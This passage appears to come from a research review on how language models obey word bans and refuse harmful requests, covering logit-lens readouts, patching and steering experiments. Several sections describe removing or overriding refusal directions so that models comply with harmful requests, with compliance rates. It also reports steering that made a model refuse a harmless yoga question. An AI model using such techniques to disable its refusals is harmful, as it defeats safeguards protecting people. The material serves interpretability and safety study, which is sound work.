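For P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is about −2.67 and the predicted failure rate is 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, it is about −0.47 and the predicted rate is 39%. The observed rates were 5% in the lowest range of P₀ and 44% in the highest.

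| P₀ | Prompts | Curve at the middle of the range | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

Even at P₀ = 1, where the model would be certain to say the word if it weren't forbidden, the curve reaches only 45%, so on average the model still obeys more often than not. Individual prompts vary a lot around the curve. Its pseudo-R² for single samples is 0.165, where 0 would mean that knowing P₀ doesn't help predict whether the model obeys.

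The failure rate also rises less steeply with P₀ than it would if the ban had a fixed strength. Prompts with P₀ near 0.5 fail about 21% of the time, which corresponds to lowering the log-odds of the forbidden word by about 1.3. The same reduction at P₀ = 0.9 would give a failure rate of 71%, far above the observed 44%. Either the ban acts more strongly against stronger defaults, or its strength varies widely between prompts.

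Some evidence suggests that the ban's effect varies. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban, and by only 0.19 when it did not. Some of this gap is built into the comparison, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remains likely.

The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in about 16% of all prompts (27% of failures and 13% of successes). This was the typical failure when the default was weak. Among the 62 failures with P₀ below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent failure.

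Rana also tested whether the model fails because it pays more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain the failures. The first version of the paper didn't measure how common its proposed signs of failure were among successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors, then reran all the experiments and replaced the old figures.

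The effect of defaults also appears in longer outputs. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models complied more than 99% of the time with constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and about 9 percentage points less often with constraints that went against it.

### The last layers settle the answer

Rana numbers Qwen's 28 layers from 0 to 27. In the logit-lens results, the forbidden word has almost no probability until layer 22, with or without the ban. Without the ban, its probability then rises in nearly the same way whether or not the model will obey the ban on that prompt. With the ban, the probability keeps rising when the model fails to obey, but when it obeys, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, as described earlier.

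For prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the final probability from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures and from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes. The lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words may share. In those successes, the probability of the whole forbidden word averaged at most 0.10.

To find out whether any layer acted against the word, Rana also calculated how much each part of a layer added to its logit. At layer 27, on the same group of prompts, the contributions under the ban were:

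| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys | −1.2 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Model says the word | −0.8 | +12.4 | +11.7 |

The last layer therefore raised the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeyed. The totals differ by about 3.2, which would change the odds between the forbidden word and a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of about 24. Roughly seven-eighths of the difference comes from a smaller feed-forward contribution, and one-eighth from attention lowering the logit more. This looks more like blocked input than an active push against the word. However, identifying suppression would require a comparison with unrelated tokens, which these figures don't include.

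The patching experiment gives the best evidence that the last layers matter. Rana ran 250 prompts with and without the ban. In the run with the ban, Rana took the residual stream after a chosen layer, at the position that produces the answer, and replaced it with the stream from the run without the ban. The remaining layers therefore started from a stream that the ban had not affected, but they could still attend to the ban at earlier positions in the prompt.

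| Stream replaced after layer | Change in the forbidden word's probability, failures | Change, successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |
| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 |
| 27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.38 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the stream after it gives the output of the run without the ban. The 0.38 in the last row is therefore the ban's whole effect on these successes. When the stream was replaced after layer 25, the forbidden word gained at most 0.07, so layers 26 and 27 alone were enough to restore most of the suppression.

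This can be read as a stop-signal experiment, although Rana doesn't describe it as one. The answer position can start to respond to the ban only after the chosen layer. Stopping still works well when two layers remain but much less well when only one does, as the race model predicts for later stop signals.

The experiment doesn't show where the model computed its substitute answer. Rana changed only the final position, so earlier positions could already have held that answer, which the last two layers then retrieved. The experiment also doesn't identify a single component responsible for the effect, since replacing any one layer's attention output changed the word's probability by at most 0.10.

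In failures, replacing the stream lowered the forbidden word's probability because the ban had, on average, raised it in this sample. The sample was balanced as far as possible across the five ranges of P₀, so it gave extra weight to weak defaults, where bans backfire most often.

### Two studies that found effects in earlier layers

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. In each prompt, they introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

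They report that rebound was usually strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the peak with related text was about 13 bits, meaning the word was roughly 9,000 times as likely as in the baseline. But the baseline was the word's average probability after the longest distractors, not its probability without a ban. The result therefore shows that the word was more likely soon after the ban than long after it, which could happen simply because the prompt had just mentioned it. In eight of the nine models, the effect fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths.

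To find the layers involved, Mann and colleagues switched off Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) one at a time. In layers 0 to 7 of the 32, the heads tended to suppress the forbidden word. Layers 8 to 16 contained both strong suppressors and strong amplifiers, and heads from layer 20 onwards generally had small effects. Some 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Suppression therefore came first and rebound in the middle, which is nearly the reverse of what we would expect from late suppression.

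Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a banned concept remains detectable inside a model that avoids mentioning it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests covering 17 concepts. For example, they used the request "Describe an arctic environment" either by itself or with one of four additions: an instruction to include a white bear, a direct ban on mentioning it, a ban that described the animal without naming it, or a ban on something unrelated.

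The linear probes detected banned concepts. Averaged over all tokens, the probe's score at layer 1 was 0.79 under a direct ban, compared with 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, and it stayed high through most of the network. At the last token alone, the difference peaked at layer 3 and then faded. Overall, scores were higher when the prompt asked for the concept than when it banned it, so the ban did not produce the strong white bear effect. The same ordering held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT when the ban only described the concept.

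Their attention results resemble Rana's. On average, the model attended slightly less to the concept's tokens when told to avoid the concept than when told to include it, although a few heads in the middle layers attended more.

The evidence that banned concepts leak into the text is weaker. Responses under a direct ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than responses without any ban (similarity scores of 0.285 and 0.273). But a ban on something unrelated gave a higher score, 0.297, so the shift may have little to do with which concept is banned. Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that no response under a direct ban named the concept, but they had excluded responses that broke the ban. Their results table includes 375 of 408 responses. If the missing 33 all named the concept, the violation rate was 8%, close to the 10% of responses that named it when nobody had mentioned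 it.

### Why the layer profiles disagree

| Study | What it measures | Where in the text | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Probability of the forbidden word as the next token | The position that produces the answer | Rises from layer 22 of 28, and falls after about layer 25 in successes |
| Mann and colleagues | Effect of switching off one attention head | After the distracting text | Suppression in early layers, mixed effects in the middle, little later |
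| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Whether a probe can detect the concept | The last token, the concept's tokens, or an average | Early peak at the last token, high in most layers otherwise |

These profiles measure different things, so they could all be true of the same model. The logit lens shows when the model is close to saying a word, while a probe can detect that the prompt is about bears long before the model forms an answer. Switching off an early head also changes what later layers do with its output, so the head can affect suppression that a later layer carries out. Mann and colleagues also tested only attention heads and left the feed-forward part in place, which accounted for most of the difference that Rana found at layer 27.

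Token position explains much of the early signal in the probe results. When Ramnauth and Scassellati restricted the probe to the concept's own tokens, it scored 0.80 at layer 0, before the model's first layer had run, whether the prompt banned the concept or told the model to include it. At that point the probe can only be detecting the word in the prompt.

The last-token results may have a similar explanation. The example ban, "Do not mention white bear", ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" does not. At layer 3 the ban scored 0.67 and the instruction to include scored 0.37, about the same as a prompt that didn't mention the concept. Describing the concept avoids the exact word but still puts its meaning in the prompt, so detecting the concept there doesn't show that the model was about to say the word.

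### How well the race model's predictions hold up

Two of the four predictions of late suppression have reasonable support for one-word answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A ban on a word fails more often when the word is a stronger default answer, and it is less effective when it reaches the answer position in a later layer. Both results would also be expected if answers competed without an inhibitor.

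The forbidden word's probability rises and then falls, which partly supports another prediction, that the unwanted answer ranks first before later layers suppress it. But the curves are averages, so they don't show how often the word ranked first. The probability could also fall because a substitute answer gains support faster.

Weakening the late layers should bring the forbidden word back, but none of the three studies tried this. A related experiment in *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which the models often completed with answers like "frog". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer 50.5% of the time. When the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the rest of the prompt, starting at a middle or later layer, accuracy rose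 to as much as 67.8%. Some of those layers had been promoting the unwanted answer.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at how the model gets such sentences right. Around layer 14 of 32, attention promoted words related to the correct alternative, such as "solid" for "not a gas", in more than 80% of examples, but suppressed words related to the negated concept in only a little over 30%. Processing a negated description is a different task from obeying a ban on a word, but the result shows that a model can avoid an answer mainly by promoting another one. This result and the positive contributions at layer 27 make competition at least as plausible as active suppression.

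### Forbidden words and refusals

In these experiments, the prompt itself forbids the word, and Rana's last two layers could get the prohibition from there. A request for burglary instructions contains no such prohibition. The tendency to refuse it comes from training and is stored in the weights, so it could take effect as soon as the model recognizes the request. A system prompt that forbids a topic resembles these experiments more than an ordinary refusal does.

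A one-word ban also leaves the model without a good alternative. The capital of France has no other obvious one-word name, whereas a model trained to refuse has learned to open with "I cannot". Models are much better at avoiding words when they can rephrase. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related ones. Gemma-3-4b followed the rules on 91% of cards when given them, and on 34% when not told which words were forbidden. GPT-OSS-20B followed them on 97% of cards when it could reason first and 72% when it couldn't, so some of its success depended on text written before the answer rather than on suppression within a single token.

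Whether a model says a single forbidden word is also settled almost immediately. A burglary guide runs to hundreds of tokens, so a model could avoid the guide's usual first word and still write the rest, or reveal parts of it indirectly.

Larger models may also be better at overriding their defaults. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models text versions of psychological tests, including the Stroop task, in which a person names the colour of a word that spells a different colour. On these items, models answered with the written word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The extra interference was much smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters. None of the nine models of that size responded on no-go trials, where the correct action is to withhold a response, while people responded on 21% of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has only 7 billion parameters, so its failure rates may overstate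 how often larger models fail to override strong defaults.

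## What intermediate layers show when a model refuses

No single token represents a compliant answer to a harmful request, such as a burglary guide, so researchers have mostly tracked the words of the refusal through the layers or trained probes to detect harmfulness. Both methods show a good deal about how a refusal arises, but much less about whether a compliant answer was more likely than a refusal in earlier layers.

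### When the words of a refusal appear

Howard and colleagues, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". For each reply, they recorded the ranks of "sorry" and the token that begins the refusal itself, such as "cannot", at each of the model's 28 layers.

At layer 18, neither token ranked first in any of the 17 replies. "Sorry" ranked first in no replies before layer 22, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. The timing of the second token varied more. It ranked first in 10 replies at layer 22, but in some others only near the end of the network.

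"Sorry" becomes the most probable word only in the last quarter of the network, but this is not a sign of suppression, because ordinary answers appear about as late in this model. Rana found that one-word answers such as "Paris" also had almost no probability before layer 22 when nothing forbade them.

By the time the model computes "sorry", it has also mostly made the choice between refusing and complying. "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, after "I" and "'m", so the alternatives at that position are words that can follow "I'm", such as "not" or "happy". If "Sure" or "To" had ranked first at the first position in earlier layers before "I" overtook it, this readout would not show it.

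Howard and colleagues tracked only tokens that the model went on to write, so they don't report which tokens ranked first in the earlier layers. Those tokens may not have been part of a harmful answer, because the logit lens often produces meaningless tokens in those layers. They warn that their result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

### What ranks first before the refusal

An older study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to showing what the refusal replaces. It applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its reply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the first few layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to 24, ordinary requests gave positive words, while harmful requests gave negative words or typical openings of a refusal. The remaining layers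 turned these into the actual first token.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful and ordinary requests had separated by about halfway through the network, and the later layers refined a negative tendency that was already there. This looks more like early diversion than late suppression. If a compliant answer had remained the most likely one until the last layers, harmful requests should have produced the same positive words as ordinary ones in the middle layers, but they did not.

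This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues sorted words by emotional tone and did not count how often a compliant opening ranked first. Llama-2-7B-Chat also complied with none of their plainly harmful requests, so the result may not apply to a model that comes closer to answering.

In the base model, Llama-2-7B, the middle layers gave formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request. The positive and negative words therefore seem to come from the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

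Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used the tuned lens on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They asked each model 3,668 open questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, several times each, and grouped the questions by how often the model refused. They followed the token that usually opens a refusal. In Llama this was "I", which began 99.5% of refusals but only 1.7% of other replies.

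On questions that Llama mostly refused, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 of 32. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from about layer 16 almost to the end of the network, although this model refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 replies. The probability of the letter that answers a multiple-choice question rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen3-8B. In both models, the refusal began to build before an ordinary short answer became readable, and continued to build over more layers.

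The slow rise of "I" from layer 11 doesn't look like a reversal in the last layers. However, Epifantsev and colleagues did not plot the usual first words of a compliant reply, which in Llama were "The" (31% of non-refusals) and "To" (28%). Their curves for "I" could look the same even if "The" had led at layer 12 and "I" had overtaken it at layer 20.

The tuned lens could also hide an early lead for "The", because it learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. If the activity at layer 12 already contains signs that the model will refuse, the tuned lens can learn to turn them into a high probability for "I", even if the unadjusted logit lens would rank "The" first. An early rise in the probability of "I" therefore shows that the refusal is predictable at that layer, but not necessarily that "I" already leads.

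Late layers can push down refusal words as well as harmful answers. In reasoning models, according to *First Token Matters* (2026), they do this even when the model later refuses, and they raise words such as "Okay".

The missing measurement is fairly simple. A researcher could track how likely "The", "To", "Sure" and "I" are at each layer at the first position of the reply, on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar wording, to see whether the compliant openings become less likely in the late layers only when the request is harmful.

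### Recognizing harm is separate from refusing

Zhou and colleagues used probes to test how early in a model harmful requests can be told apart from ordinary ones. They trained two simple classifiers on activity at the last position of the prompt, using models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance before the first layer, but were more than 95% accurate within a few layers.

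The classifiers did almost as well on base models, which have had no training to refuse. So a probe that detects harm in an early layer has not found a refusal, or even a tendency to refuse. The classifiers may also have picked up differences in topic or style as well as harmfulness, because the harmful requests came from published safety tests, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones.

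Researchers don't agree on which layers make harm easiest to detect. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to detect harmful conduct in records of AI agents at work. The probes scored highest at layer 22 of 36 (80.9 out of 100) and slightly lower at the last layer (79.0). *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that later layers worked better in two instruction-tuned models, although the trend was statistically clear in only one of them. The base model showed no trend.

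Zhao and colleagues used the clusters described earlier to compute a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each by subtracting one group's average activity from the other's. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were at right angles.

To check that the directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. That answer tended to change to "Certainly" when the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the model's activity, but generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction.

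A reader pointed out to Zhao and colleagues that the model's answer of "No" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model still represents the request as harmless, or that the refusal direction makes it produce negative words. They replied that the direction may elicit refusal words without a deeper decision to decline. If so, a readout of the refusal direction partly measures which words the model is about to produce.

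The test has also had mixed results elsewhere. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the direction reversed 23% of answers at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that matched the size of the change and compared it with random directions.

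The angle between the two directions varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed them in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They were most alike around layer 12, diverged between layers 20 and 28, and were nearly at right angles at layer 27. The researchers found a similar structure in five model families.

They also found that during the first 32 tokens of a harmful answer, the model's activity still marked the content as harmful, sometimes even when the model had not detected the harm in the request. A model can therefore detect that a text is harmful and still continue writing it.

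In the race model's terms, a harmfulness direction resembles the detection of a stop signal, and a refusal direction resembles the stop process. Finding both gives little evidence about the go process, because none of these probes tested whether a draft of the harmful answer was present, and the two directions could separate late without one.

### Does the prompt settle the outcome?

Linear probes can predict almost perfectly whether a model will refuse before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained such probes on the last token of the prompt in seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and the probes scored between 0.992 and 0.996 out of 1. The researchers conclude that the refusal comes before its wording.

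The probe predicts refusal two tokens before "sorry", so the refusal comes first in token order, but not necessarily in layer order. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe used layer 22, the same layer at which "sorry" usually becomes the top prediction two tokens later. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it used layer 24. Howard and colleagues chose the layers that predicted best, so earlier layers might have done nearly as well.

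The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last position of the prompt, so the probe at layer 22 could be detecting that the model is about to output "I". That result would also be consistent with late suppression, provided the suppression had begun by layer 22.

An informal analysis of Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, concluded that the model decides whether to refuse while processing the prompt. It found a feature at layer 16 that was active while the model read the prompt and inactive at every measured step of the response. Switching the feature off only during prompt processing changed the output that followed. The analysis presented this as evidence against continuous suppression while the model writes.

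This is weak evidence that refusal is determined while the model processes the prompt. The analysis included no refusal rates for the intervention and relied on an unusual system for classifying prompts. It also didn't establish which prompt position mattered. At the last position, a late layer could still have suppressed the first word of a harmful answer.

Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of closely matched requests, one acceptable and one not, and moved activity from one to the other at the position just before the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing activity from the harmful request with activity from the harmless one reliably weakened the tendency to refuse only below layer 15. At layer 16, halfway through the network, the swap no longer had a consistent effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is determined early in this model's network.

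The reverse change, inserting harmful content at layer 16, still made the model lean more towards refusal, so the outcome was not yet fixed in both directions. This result is based on 36 pairs of requests. In the same kind of test on OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, removing harmful content still had an effect at the equivalent point, which suggests that the outcome is fixed later in that model.

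### Conflicting evidence about Llama

*The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 separates harmful from safe requests only near its last layers, while Qwen-2.5 does so at about 40% of its depth. Other measurements detect harmfulness, and even signs of refusal, much earlier in Llama-3.1, so the late separation may not mean that the decision to refuse is made late.

*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into features people can interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 3 mainly responded to individual words and local cues. Harmful queries activated features for concrete scenarios at layer 7, for harmful intent and deception at layer 11, and for broader policy violations at layer 15.

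| What researchers measured in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer, out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Features for harmful scenarios, intent and policy violations | 7, 11 and 15 | *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* |
| First token of a refusal starts to gain probability | About 11 | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike | About 12 | Chua and colleagues |
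| Removing harmful content stops having a consistent effect | 15 to 16 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Probe predicts refusal best | 24 | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |
| Overall activity differs sharply between harmful and safe requests | Last few | *The Geometry of Refusal* |

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes an earlier study of other models by Li and colleagues, in which harmful and ordinary requests began to diverge in the middle of the network too, within a small group of layers.

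These findings are compatible if the early difference is small compared with everything else in the residual stream. Suppose each of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's stream varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests differ from safe ones by 3 on average along a single dimension. A probe that reads this dimension classifies about 93% of requests correctly. But the average squared distance between two requests is 8,192 if they are the same kind and 8,201 if one is harmful and the other safe, an increase of only 0.1%, which a measure of overall difference would barely detect.

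Real activity is less regular than this, but Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern in OLMo-3-7B, where the direction that controls refusal was among the 10% of directions along which the model's activity varies least. The large difference in Llama's last layers may come from turning an existing tendency into different words, since producing "I" takes very different final activity from producing "To". That makes the difference poor evidence that the model decides late, and no evidence that it drafts a harmful answer first.

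### Limits of these readouts

The logit lens is least reliable in the layers where an early harmful answer would have to show up. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) converted the directions for recognizing harm into vocabulary tokens at several depths. At layers 5 and 15, the results were mostly structural fragments in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. At the last layer, the results for Llama were words for forbidden topics, but those for Qwen2.5 still looked like computer code.

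Probes can easily detect harmfulness at layers where the lens produces nonsense. A draft of a burglary guide could in principle also exist in a form that the lens doesn't translate into words, so the absence of "Sure" or "To" at layer 15 is weak evidence that no draft answer exists.

A refusal direction computed at one depth can be worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts at another. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. After one pass through Ouro-1.4B, a newly trained probe separated the two kinds of prompt with a score of 0.96, while the refusal direction from the final pass scored 0.88 on the same activations. In a larger version of the model, the gap was much smaller (0.98 and 0.97). A researcher who applies a late direction to earlier layers may therefore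 conclude that the prompts become separable later than they do.

Information that a probe can read may also have little influence on the refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe could identify moral content with 100% accuracy, then transferred increasingly large parts of this information between matched requests. Transferring 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal.

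That comparison used 42 pairs, too few to establish the gap between judgement and refusal with confidence. The gap also didn't appear in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the moral information affected refusal about as much as it affected judgement. Refusal may therefore depend more on what a probe detects in some models than in others.

Small samples also limit the lens results. "Sorry" took the lead by layer 23 in all 17 refusals that Howard and colleagues examined. Even if these were a random sample of the model's refusals, up to about 16% of its refusals could behave differently, at the 95% confidence limit. The 17 refusals were also unusually uniform, all opening with the same words. A refusal that begins with a warning, or a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, could take a different path through the layers.

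## Experiments that change a model's internal activity

In an intervention, researchers change the information at a layer and check whether the model then behaves differently. Unlike a readout, this tests whether the model uses that information. In experiments on refusal, researchers have added a direction to the residual stream, removed one, copied activity between runs, or set some of the model's weights to zero.

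An intervention that works at a given layer doesn't show that the model computes the refusal there, because the residual stream carries each layer's output to all later layers. Suppose layer 5 of a 32-layer model writes a signal to refuse and layer 28 turns it into "I cannot". Removing the signal at layer 13 would stop the refusal, even though layer 13 played no part in producing it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a demonstration on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Subtracting a refusal direction at layer 0 left the replies unchanged, while subtracting it at layer 13 made the model comply. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with only 65% accuracy at layer 0 but made no errors at layer 13. The model's activations therefore contained a usable refusal signal by layer 13, but an earlier layer could have produced it.

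Interventions can also push a model into states it would never reach by itself. A good experiment therefore compares the chosen change with a random one of the same size and checks that the model still writes coherent text.

### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues began this line of work in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate direction for every layer. They then used separate prompts to pick the direction that affected refusal most and other behaviour least.

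The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed at every layer and every token. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

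The effect was less complete in the Llama-2 models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers to 62.9% of them, but to only 4.4% when it was also given its default system prompt. The system prompt made almost no difference in Qwen 72B (79.2% without it and 78.0% with it).

These results fit late suppression and early diversion equally well. The researchers removed the direction throughout the network, including while the model read the request. They had also computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so removing it may have weakened both the model's recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse, two things that Zhao and colleagues later separated. The model might then have treated a burglary request like a question about changing a lock and formed an answer only after the direction was removed. The reply could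 have looked the same if the answer had already formed and the direction had been suppressing it.

The method also can't reveal a direction that exists only in the last layers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which follows the same procedure, states that the direction must come from the first 80% of the network, which excludes layers 26 to 31 in a 32-layer model. The selected direction will therefore come from an early or middle layer whatever the last layers do.

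In an informal replication with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher tested whether any one layer was essential to refusal. When the researcher removed each layer's own refusal direction from that layer, the model complied with 97% of harmful prompts. When the researcher skipped layer 12, the source of the best single direction, the model complied with 98%. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers, but this is a weak test because, if neighbouring layers have similar directions, the removal at layer 13 also deletes any refusal signal that layer 12 added.

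### Several directions, and models where one is not enough

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as refusing to help with a crime, declining a task beyond the model's abilities, and pointing out that a request is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

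Adding any of the directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers added a direction more strongly, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for two directions, one for refusals due to missing knowledge and one for safety refusals. Adding either generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama, and the choice affected the reason the model gave.

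Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. A model can therefore have several ways of refusing, even if activating any one of them produces the same result, so a direction that can cause a refusal may not be the one that normally does.

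A single direction explains even less in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a single direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal also typically reduced the models' performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

A reasoning model's written reasoning appears to contribute to its refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from refusing, using a direction taken from the end of the user's instruction. With the original reasoning left in place, this reversed at most 39% of refusals. Removing the reasoning raised compliance to 70%. The tokens already written had kept pushing the model towards refusal, which is an effect in token depth.

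Results from OpenAI's open-weight models differ most from the original finding. Reblitz-Richardson tested three refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B on a varied set of new requests. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and the one from the end of the reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

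*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found three separable directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. One captured the model's impression of harm before it began to reason, and changing it shifted behaviour smoothly, though large changes damaged the model's abilities. A second, called the mismatch direction, reflected whether the reasoning fitted the prompt. Pushing it one way made the model comply at once, and the other way led to self-doubt and repetitive loops.

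The third, the usual refusal direction, was the easiest of the three to read with a linear classifier, but changing it made the model deliberate endlessly. So the direction that best predicts a refusal may be a poor guide to what controls it.

### Evidence that refusals depend on later layers

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that a model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it. They computed a "compliant persona" direction as the difference in activity between system prompts that told a model to be compliant and prompts that told it the opposite. They added this direction at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tried to restore refusals on 313 harmful prompts.

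| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, with its direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
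| Persona, with its direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, with its direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, with its direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored most refusals, but removing a random direction there did not, so the effect was specific to the persona. The persona and refusal directions were only weakly opposed, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li infer that the persona doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal, although even a small overlap can matter when the added vector is large.

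The comparison between layers is less informative than it looks because the persona was added at layer 20. Removing it at that layer deleted it immediately, while removal at layer 18 had nothing to delete yet. If the persona had been added at layer 8, layer 8 might have been the best place to remove it.

The early attempt to restore refusal also has a problem. Zhong and Li had checked that adding their refusal direction at layer 14 could make the models refuse benign requests. But when they removed the persona at layer 22 in Llama, also adding that direction at layer 14 cut refusals from 85.9% to 31.9%. Because the addition made refusals rarer, the result doesn't show whether an ordinary early refusal signal would have survived. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate kind of failure.

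With the persona, 42.2% of Llama's replies complied, while 56.2% were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful content. This is weak support for the idea that refusal suppresses a complete answer the model has already formed.

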